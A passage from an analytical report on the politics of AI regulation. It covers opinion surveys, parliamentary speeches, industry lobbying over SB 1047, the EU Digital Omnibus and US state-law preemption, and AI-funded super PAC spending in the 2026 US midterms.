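Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for AI regulation in general increased with income, education and knowledge of AI. If the people who gain from AI opposed regulation, one might expect less support among those with the best prospects. Occupation made no significant difference. But people who combined high education and income with managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else, and preferred government control more strongly. Professionals may want AI regulated but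 care more than others about continued innovation.

People who expected AI to affect them personally also had a stronger preference for safety. This counts against the idea that involvement with AI leads people to defend it, although some of them may have expected AI to harm them. The study did not measure who had gained from AI, and respondents did not have to give up anything for safety. They might have chosen differently if a proposal had meant losing a tool they used every day.

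Left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation in the seven countries. However, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that in a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany, support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the EU's proposed rules were appropriate. Ideology may matter more when people are judging a real law, but the two studies also differ in their questions, countries and dates.

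### The search for a pro-AI majority

Some advocates of AI think they can still build a majority for deployment. An essay in City Journal argues this from an Echelon Insights poll that sorted Americans into seven "tribes" by their views of 13 industries. The essay describes four of the tribes as supporters or potential supporters, but it does not name a sponsor or give the poll's sample size or dates. Net favorability is the percentage who view AI favorably minus the percentage who view it unfavorably.

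| Tribe | Share of voters | Net favorability toward AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive Deployers | 13% | +84 |
| Center-Right Abundance | 17% | +56 |
| Center-Left Abundance | 12% | −6 |
| Passive Youth | 18% | Skeptical; no figure given |

The two favorable tribes make up 30 percent of voters. Winning over the whole center-left tribe would bring the total to 42 percent, and reaching a majority would still take a little under half of Passive Youth. This assumes that everyone in the favorable tribes supports deployment, but even a net rating of +84 doesn't mean that everyone does.

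The tribes also do not show that gains from AI produce support. Echelon Insights grouped people by their opinions, so its enthusiasts may have liked new technology before AI benefited them. The most favorable tribe skews young, and so does the skeptical one the essay hopes to win over. Both presumably include people facing the weak entry-level hiring shown in the payroll data, so age and exposure to AI are evidently poor guides to who will support it.

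The essay proposes winning people over by spreading AI's capabilities widely, on the theory that those who can use AI to start businesses or do unfamiliar work will come to favor it. This theory resembles the argument that adoption creates supporters, but the poll does not test it. A test would have to measure people's views before and after they gained something from AI.

### Whether using AI changes people's minds

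Americans' approval of AI has not risen with their use of it, which suggests that using AI does not make people like it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI daily at work rose from 15 to 23 percent between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it at work fell from 58 to 45 percent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that views of AI had become more negative as use increased. Seven in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Generation Z was the most pessimistic. Pew Research Center found that about one in four Americans used chatbots daily, but that more people expected AI to harm them than to benefit them.

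These trends do not rule out the possibility that using AI raises approval of it. Suppose 60 percent of people who use AI at work approve of it, compared with 30 percent of people who don't. If using it caused the whole difference, the increase in use that NORC measured would raise approval among all workers by only about 4 points, from 42.6 to 46.5 percent. Bad news about jobs or accidents could easily outweigh that.

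In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to do three short tasks in July 2023: improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half of the participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to, so the experiment can separate the effect of using it from other influences.

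People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. This is the most direct evidence here that using AI can weaken support for regulation.

However, the same people became more supportive of government-funded training and placed themselves further to the left. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues think the experience made people worry about others, who might lose out through no fault of their own. The move to the left may partly reflect the order of the questions, because the survey asked about social policy before ideology and people may have wanted their answers to match.

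In the British panel study, by contrast, the workers who gained moved toward the Conservatives and away from state intervention. A worker who responded like the ChatGPT users might oppose limits on AI without putting market efficiency ahead of collective welfare, and could still vote for a left-wing party that promised to help people displaced by AI.

The experiment has limits. It measured opinions minutes after a session of about half an hour, and participants gained nothing lasting. The question asked about limiting "some forms of AI", which could mean anything from chatbots to weapons. All participants already had accounts, although only 30 percent used ChatGPT weekly. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, which describes the research, notes that workers may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more capable and companies use it more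 widely. The systems of late 2026 can do far more of a person's job than the ones these participants tried.

Many people would also still support regulation after a 10-point effect. Suppose 40 of the hypothetical company's 60 workers wanted limits on AI, roughly the proportion of Americans who think AI is moving too fast. If using AI changed the minds of six, 34 would still want limits.

Evidence from people's real jobs is only correlational. *What is Work For?*, the four-country survey that linked exposure to AI at work with more favorable views of its wider impact, also asked what people valued in their jobs. The answers suggest that views of AI's political impact depend on more than financial gains. About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits, and they took the most negative view of AI's political impact. But among workers who expected AI to harm their industry,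 pessimism about politics rose most steeply in those who valued purpose, company or status. A fifth of all workers said they would keep their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary.

A raise might not make up for AI that made these workers' jobs dull, and which tasks AI takes over might matter more to them than how much time it saves. A nurse, for example, might welcome software that writes reports but resent software that talks to patients. Google DeepMind supported the study and employs its author, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat it, though the findings do not especially favor the industry.

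### From a gain to support for deployment

The argument about AI's winners holds only if workers gain from AI, credit AI for the gain, approve of AI as a result, and then oppose rules that would slow its use. To affect policy, they must also vote or speak up on that basis. Each of the main studies covers a different part of this sequence.

| Study | Gain | Vote | Approval of AI | Views on AI rules |
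|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues | Each worker's pay | Party support and turnout | Not measured | Not measured |
| Antoniades and colleagues | Local hiring and unemployment | County results | Not measured | Not measured |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Help with three tasks | Left-right position only | Measured | Measured |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Not measured | Not measured | Perceived risk | Measured |

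None of these studies shows the full chain, and combining their results does not show it either. The British workers whose pay rose were not the people who tried ChatGPT. Gallego and colleagues point out that voters can reward a government because life is going well without connecting this to technology. That would help the governing party, but it would not give AI companies a constituency they could call on when a bill came up.

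People could also support AI adoption without any gain in pay, since platform power requires only that users would miss a popular assistant. Polls about the general pace of AI would not detect this support, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still object to losing the assistant they use.

A company that introduced an AI tool to its staff in stages, as the customer-support firm did, could provide a much better test. Researchers would record pay, hours and opinions before and after each group received the tool, and continue for a year or two. They would need to ask about specific rules, such as a safety test that delayed the next version by six months. They would also need to ask how far workers would go to oppose those rules, because signing a petition takes only a minute, while changing their vote would mean giving up the other policies of the party they would otherwise support.

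## How parties, governments and lobbying have shaped AI rules

Most people in the surveys put safety ahead of innovation, but politicians who discuss AI and jobs in parliament mostly propose speeding up adoption. In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (September 2026), Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg studied 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Only 5,317 of them connected AI with work. Of the responses these speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were enablement, meaning public policy that speeds adoption through investment, infrastructure or support for firms. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation for people who lose out 2.3 percent.

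### How Chueri and Törnberg coded the speeches

A search for AI terms in many languages produced 19,411 candidate speeches, many of them unrelated to work. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then processed each speech in its original language and selected those that connected AI with jobs, skills, pay or control in the workplace. It also labeled whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done. A speech could get two labels of each kind, so a minister's promise of subsidies for small firms and courses for their staff would count as both enablement and training. The model did not receive the speaker's party, which made it harder for party stereotypes to affect the labels.

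The model agreed with the lead human coder on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8 percent of 538 speeches. In labeling the proposed responses, it scored 0.88, where 1 means no missed or mistaken labels. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, and agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent. Errors at these rates could not close the gap between enablement and regulation. Compensation came up only about 125 times, so its exact share is less certain, but even another hundred mentions would raise it to just about 4 percent.

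### Left, right and government

Parties of every kind talk about AI and work at similar rates, but they describe it very differently.

| Party family | How its speakers mostly describe AI at work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | Threat, less consistently | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
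| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats | Opportunity | Enablement |
| Radical right | Opportunity | Enablement |

The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties fit new issues into the themes they already use. Radical-right politicians talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind, and AI investment fits those themes more easily than union rights or workplace rules do. Another possible reason is that the earlier research was largely about industrial robots and manual work, while generative AI affects many office jobs held by graduates, who may put less pressure on these parties.

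The regulation and enablement categories also include some unexpected content. The largest part of the regulation category, 36 percent, concerned copyright, the media and creative work, while only 13 percent concerned rules on how software manages workers. Much of the enablement discussion was about national investment and the state's own ability to use AI. A party that wants the government to buy computers and subsidize adoption favors state intervention in the market, and a subsidy that costs more than it yields would be inefficient.

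Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favor enablement, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for party family, country and year. Party family mattered more than being in office. Governments answer for economic growth, buy technology for public services and have national AI strategies to defend. *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, a 2026 Irish Times column, reports that the British finance minister, Rachel Reeves, admits there will be "bumps in the road" while seeking the fastest AI adoption in the G7. The column describes this as understandable in a country with weak growth, though out of touch with many voters. Part of the difference between governing and opposition parties may also arise because ministers use speeches to announce programs, while opposition members use them to find fault.

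Parliamentary speeches are a poor guide to later laws. Seventeen of the 33 parliaments belong to EU countries, where the EU sets the main AI rules, so their members have less reason to propose any. The low figure for compensation may also be misleading, because unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs to AI even if nobody mentions AI when debating it. The study also concentrates on lower houses, so it leaves out the US Senate, which in 2025 held the most important American vote on AI regulation.

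### Access, changes in the text and causes

Proving that lobbying shaped a law requires showing that a company reached the people writing it, that the text changed in the company's favor, and that it would not have changed otherwise. Access is easy to document, but evidence that lobbying caused the change is rare, because officials and companies seldom publish their private discussions and a legislator may have agreed with the company from the start.

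In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe how companies seek influence. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They define regulatory capture as any policy against the public interest that results from industry influence. This definition is broader than the one in Stigler's theory and also covers rules that are too weak or missing.

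| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Warning that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic research | 10 | Funding university laboratories that need companies' computers |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was built |
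| Status | 7 | Politicians deferring to admired technology executives |

These numbers measure how often experts thought a channel mattered, not how well it works. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would not always agree on what the public interest is. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy by then, though many worried about its influence.

They mostly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a model already cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out rivals. It predicts that other groups will try to capture an AI regulator, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies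 whose work AI threatens. The prominence of copyright in the parliamentary speeches fits that prediction, although protecting musicians from unpaid copying may also be good policy.

Industry has far more access to policymakers than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. But access does not guarantee results. Sam Altman had a friendly Senate hearing in 2023, yet Congress did not create the licensing agency he asked for.

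A change in a law's text is better evidence of influence than lobbying alone. Yew and Judge (2025) report in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google asked for open-source software to be excluded from an early draft of the EU AI Act. The final Act exempts much open-source AI, though not systems put to banned or high-risk uses. Google got much of what it wanted, but so did universities and small developers, and legislators could have favored the exemption to help them.

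SB 1047, the California bill on the most capable models, provides stronger evidence that lobbying affects AI rules. Anthropic proposed changes to it in the summer of 2024. In August the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed it and said that the amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. Many companies still opposed the bill, and AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow measure "with all their might". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The evidence that lobbying led to the veto is weaker than the evidence that it led to the amendments, because Newsom's stated reason was not the companies' own.

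### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can use safety work to hold off regulation. Their main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to make these promises credible. When legislators propose binding rules, the same companies say that the science of testing is too young. Anthropic said of SB 1047 that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

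A test may be good enough to guide a company that can revise it next month, yet too crude to write into a law that takes years to change. Yew and Judge are concerned that government institutes and university researchers, some of them with company funding, give the voluntary system an authority that makes binding rules look unnecessary. They do not say that the tests are useless or that companies are insincere.

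One way to tell whether a company is being cautious or obstructive is to ask what rules it would accept now. A law could require developers to run tests and publish the results without specifying which tests to use. A company worried only about bad tests should have little objection to such a law, while one that wants no outside control would still oppose it. Yew and Judge analyze arguments but do not measure whether any of them changed a legislator's mind.

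The risk of capture can also be an argument against regulation. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects big technology companies to shape any law written specifically for AI, for the reasons Olson and Stigler gave. Dickinson would leave most problems to general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts, which courts can apply to AI case by case and which are harder for one industry to rewrite. But suing takes money and usually comes after the harm. And if Wei and colleagues' interviewees are right, the industry often lobbies to prevent new laws.

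### What companies put in writing

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before they adopt it. Some people fear that companies will overwhelm officials with technical evidence nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), using 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

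Businesses offered less evidence than most other organizations. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, while a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were no more likely than other organizations to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, only ten of them businesses, produced 55 percent of all self-citations.

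Tran and colleagues take the difference as a sign that civil society groups act as "honest brokers", who give officials more options, while companies argue for a particular result. Counting sources cannot really show this, because an advocacy group could cite forty studies that all support the same ban, and a company could describe several workable options from experience without citing anything.

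The study also dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and it could not measure the comments' effects because many of the proposals had not led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work finding that businesses have more influence than others on final rules. They also cite an analysis of 854 rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. A company with good access to officials may also save its best arguments for a meeting.

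### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its main changes to the AI Act on November 19, 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justified the changes on the grounds that governments were late in naming regulators and that the technical standards explaining how to comply with the high-risk rules were not ready. Without those standards, companies would have to guess what the law required.

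In July 2025 the heads of more than forty large European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had already publicly called for a two-year pause. The Commission then invited evidence on the package and received 513 responses by October 14, five weeks before it published the proposal. It reported broad support for simpler rules but did not break the responses down by sender in its explanatory memorandum. More than a hundred civil society organizations opposed the wider package as an attack on digital rights.

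Parliament and the national governments changed the proposal considerably.

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare decisions | Start once standards or other support tools are available | Start 16 months late, in December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Same approach | Start 12 months late, in August 2028 |
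| Staff knowledge of AI | Duty passes from companies to the Commission and governments | Companies keep a weaker duty |
| AI in machinery | Guidance on how the two sets of rules fit together | Machinery law takes the lead |
| AI-made sexual images and child abuse material | No new ban | Two new bans |

The change to the machinery law was among the most contested. European Union negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but were still arguing over which products the AI Act should cover. The Commission had proposed amending the AI Act and a civil aviation law, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the machinery law as well. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official reason, which is that the AI Act and the machinery law might overlap when applied to the same machine.

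The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted amendments in March and replaced them with the agreed text on June 16. Members voted 423 to 57 for the text, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). National governments gave final approval at the end of June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The law entered into force on July 27, six days before the original high-risk rules would have started to apply.

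Critics disagree about whether the EU conceded too much or too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because companies will face much the same demands later. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* argues that dominant companies will gain most from looser limits on using sensitive data for AI, since smaller ones will struggle to document the required safeguards.

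The Commission did not test the changes against either efficiency or welfare. It estimated savings of 297 to 433 million euros, mostly from less paperwork, but carried out no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no real options to compare. The savings come to less than one euro for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. If waiting longer for protection costs people more than that on average, and the benefits the Commission could not quantify are small, the changes fail the Kaldor-Hicks test. Nobody has published an estimate of that average cost.

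Pressure from firms and worry about Europe's competitiveness help explain the delay. The Commission presented the package as a way to strengthen competitiveness, and companies had asked for a longer pause than they got. But the standards were missing, and even a government with no interest in pleasing business might have postponed rules that nobody knew how to apply. Companies help write the standards, so they could have caused some of the lateness. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected this, but one person's suspicion is not enough to establish it.

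The machinery exemption looks more like the result of one industry's influence. It is a technical change that mainly affects one group of manufacturers, and Olson's theory predicts that such groups do well on such issues. The exemption also suggests that firms other than AI companies sometimes shape AI rules.

Pressure from voters is the most likely explanation for the new bans. Early in 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualized pictures of real women and children, causing outrage across Europe. Within months, legislators added bans that the Commission had not proposed. This fits Culpepper and Lee's account of how a scandal can overcome the public's lack of organization. Workers seem to have had less success, since the main changes gave them no new rights and delayed the rules on hiring software.

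### The American fight over state laws

Congress has passed few rules for AI companies, so states have written their own. California, for example, passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A national law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules is called preemption. It would remove much of the regulation that American AI companies face.

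A single federal AI law could be more efficient than separate state laws. If fifty states each had rules that cost a company $100,000 a year to follow, the company would pay $5 million a year. A national rule that cost $1 million a year could be stricter than any of the state rules and still save the company money. This is a reason to replace state laws with a federal one, but not to remove them without a replacement.

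In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state rules, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed it as too blunt. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* also opposed it, and warned against accepting weak federal rules instead. It called for bans on the worst uses, testing before release, limits on data collection and stronger antitrust enforcement.

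Opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress against the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money and then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Tennessee has a law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and Blackburn decided the compromise did not protect such laws well enough. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

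Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear that it would lose. Still, the companies that wanted it lost despite having money, access and the House on their side. Its supporters failed again in December, when congressional leaders left preemption out of the annual defense bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

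An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a state can keep enforcing its AI rules unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may still discourage states from passing more. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* describes federal AI safety regulation as on "indefinite hold", so strong national rules are not imminent.

Lobbying by firms explains why preemption kept coming back after each defeat, but neither lobbying nor rivalry with China explains the defeats. Supporters made the same argument about the race with China in July and in December, and it persuaded the president but not the Senate. The decision-maker had changed. A senator has to deal with governors, attorneys general and local industries at home, while a president in a second term can sign an order without their votes.

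Voters probably had less direct influence than the lopsided vote suggests. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but few were following a clause in a budget bill. State officials were following it, and they were much easier to organize than the public because they are a small group and each stood to lose power. By defending their own authority, they also protected state laws on workers, children and consumers that those groups might not have saved by themselves.

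Organized workers had some influence in Tennessee, where the music industry is large and already had a law to defend. People whose jobs AI might affect but who had no such law or union were largely absent from the fight. So were the ordinary people who benefit from AI and were expected to defend its adoption. Companies, investors and their allies in government campaigned for preemption, but there was little sign of employees or chatbot users asking Congress to protect AI from state regulation.

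## AI money, data centers and voters in the 2026 US midterm elections

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 gave employees and chatbot users who would never lobby Congress a chance to reward candidates who favored AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called the midterms the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. If AI's gains had produced a voting bloc for deployment, candidates with the industry's support should have done better than similar candidates without it. There is no sign that they did. But Democrats won so widely that the industry's losses are weaker evidence of a backlash than many headlines suggested.

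### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates, as NOTUS explains. Super PACs must disclose their donors and may not coordinate their spending with a campaign. Many have an affiliated nonprofit, which can keep its donors secret.

Leading the Future, the largest industry network, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Late in the campaign, it added Building the Future to support candidates who favor data centers. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network raised $80.8 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg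 Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. These three households supplied 93 percent of the money, which fits Olson's prediction that small groups with large stakes will organize.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic had given $40 million by November, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). It barred the nonprofit from using this money to influence federal elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigns. Most of the nonprofit's other donors are unknown, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1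 million directly to the Public First super PAC, and several of the company's researchers gave six-figure sums.

Some of the people who have gained most from AI therefore paid to elect candidates who would regulate it. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics suspect Anthropic of favoring rules that would help its own business, and Peltzman's point about fixed costs explains how such rules could do so. Even so, the split complicates the argument that those who gain from AI will defend its deployment, because the companies disagree about the conditions under which it should be deployed.

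Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, drew on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They mostly attacked candidates friendly to the industry and hoped to make AI money a political liability.

### Primaries and safe seats

News reports often combined the AI industry's election spending with the larger sum spent by the cryptocurrency industry. The two industries' super PACs spent about $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). For comparison, all super PACs together spent $2.7 billion in the 2024 elections (Federal Election Commission, 2025).

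Estimates of each side's spending differ. Gage puts it at $27.9 million for groups opposed to strict regulation and $44.4 million for groups in favor, while Citation Needed puts spending by Leading the Future alone at $37.6 million. Without the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against a single candidate, the two estimates of industry spending are close. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Election filings show far less direct spending by its network's two party committees. The Democratic committee spent $18.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and the Republican one spent $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Part of the difference is money from Anthropic that Public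 First Action, a nonprofit, could not spend on federal elections.

Most of the money arrived before the general election. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Money probably has more effect in a primary, because fewer people vote and they can't use party labels to choose between the candidates. In March, Leading the Future's candidates won all three Republican House primaries it had entered in Texas and North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the seats as safe enough to all but guarantee three new allies in Congress, but the North Carolina winner, Laurie Buckhout, lost in November.

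The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

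Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Public First's $15 million probably also helped.

Spending on this scale can influence politicians even if it changes few votes. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble, and that decision would not show up in election results. White thinks much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress comes from this kind of fear, which their losses in November should have reduced.

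The AI networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

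Wins in safe seats are weak evidence of the money's effect or of voters' views. Fairshake, the main crypto network, advertised that it had won 86 of 93 races. White shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### What happened in the competitive races

The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner and found that the side backed by AI or crypto groups had lost nine. Across the twelve races, the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending on the Ohio Senate race, in which Sherrod Brown defeated Jon Husted. Because of that concentration, and because three of the nine losses involved no AI money, the count is better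 evidence about crypto spending than about AI spending.

The next table shows only the AI money, for twelve candidates whom one of the two main networks helped. It excludes safe seats. The amounts include primary spending, and the Colorado figure is money spent against Rutinel's opponent.

| Race | Candidate | Network | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
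| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Texas 35th | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First | $1.5 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
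| Texas 9th | Alexandra Mealer (R) | Public First | $905,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $263,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First | $599,000 | Won |
| Ohio 7th | Brian Poindexter (D) | Public First | $570,000 | Won |
| Pennsylvania 7th | Bob Brooks (D) | Public First | $263,000 | Won |

Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gets eleven of the twelve results right, compared with seven for guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose. Among Republicans, Public First's candidates won one race out of five and Leading the Future's won none out of three. If voters were punishing candidates for industry support, Republicans with money from the pro-safeguards side should have done noticeably better than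 those with industry money.

All eleven general-election targets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost. Both groups targeted Husted, so the eleven targets were ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the groups' influence is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. A swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, but one race is weak evidence that the groups made a difference.

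### The size of the national swing

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans (Hallas, 2026, *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028*). Given those results, the South Carolina Senate race, Leading the Future's largest loss in November, looks less unusual. Darline Graham had held the seat only since July, after the death of her brother Lindsey. The industry's money may have hurt her, because her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and an outside group ran advertisements saying that data centers were bankrolling her campaign.

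Donald Trump carried South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024, and Graham lost it by 4.4 points, a shift of about 22 points. In Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, the Democratic Senate candidate did 21 points better than the 2024 result, according to The Bench's *Election Night 2026* (2026). In Texas, where White lists crypto spending but no AI spending, the Democrat did 25.5 points better. The Bench is a Democratic group that supported both candidates and picked its best results, so these figures show that large swings were possible without much AI money but don't establish the typical swing.

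Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day were boosters. The article does not give the share of boosters among House Republicans who won. If 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 in any group of 15. Newsweek's ratings also show that Republicans supported data centers far more than Democrats did, so almost any election that Republicans lost would have removed mostly data center supporters. A fairer test would compare the results of Republican boosters and skeptics in similar districts.

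Other journalists argue from single races. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District. Data centers could well have decided a close race somewhere, but so could other issues in the same race, such as prices and President Trump's unpopularity.

### How the industry read the results

In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future's donors may have agreed, since the network had just reported a quarter with no new donations (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). After the election, the network said it was committed to several election cycles and that 2028 would show who really cared.

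Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates how well it did, since many of the Republicans it backed lost. It wanted both parties to support AI safeguards, but outside safe seats its success came almost entirely from Democrats.

### Why data centers became a voting issue

The results were much clearer when people voted on data centers directly. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local measures on data centers in ten states. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centers. A Wisconsin community will now require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Opponents of development lost only in Harwood,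 North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

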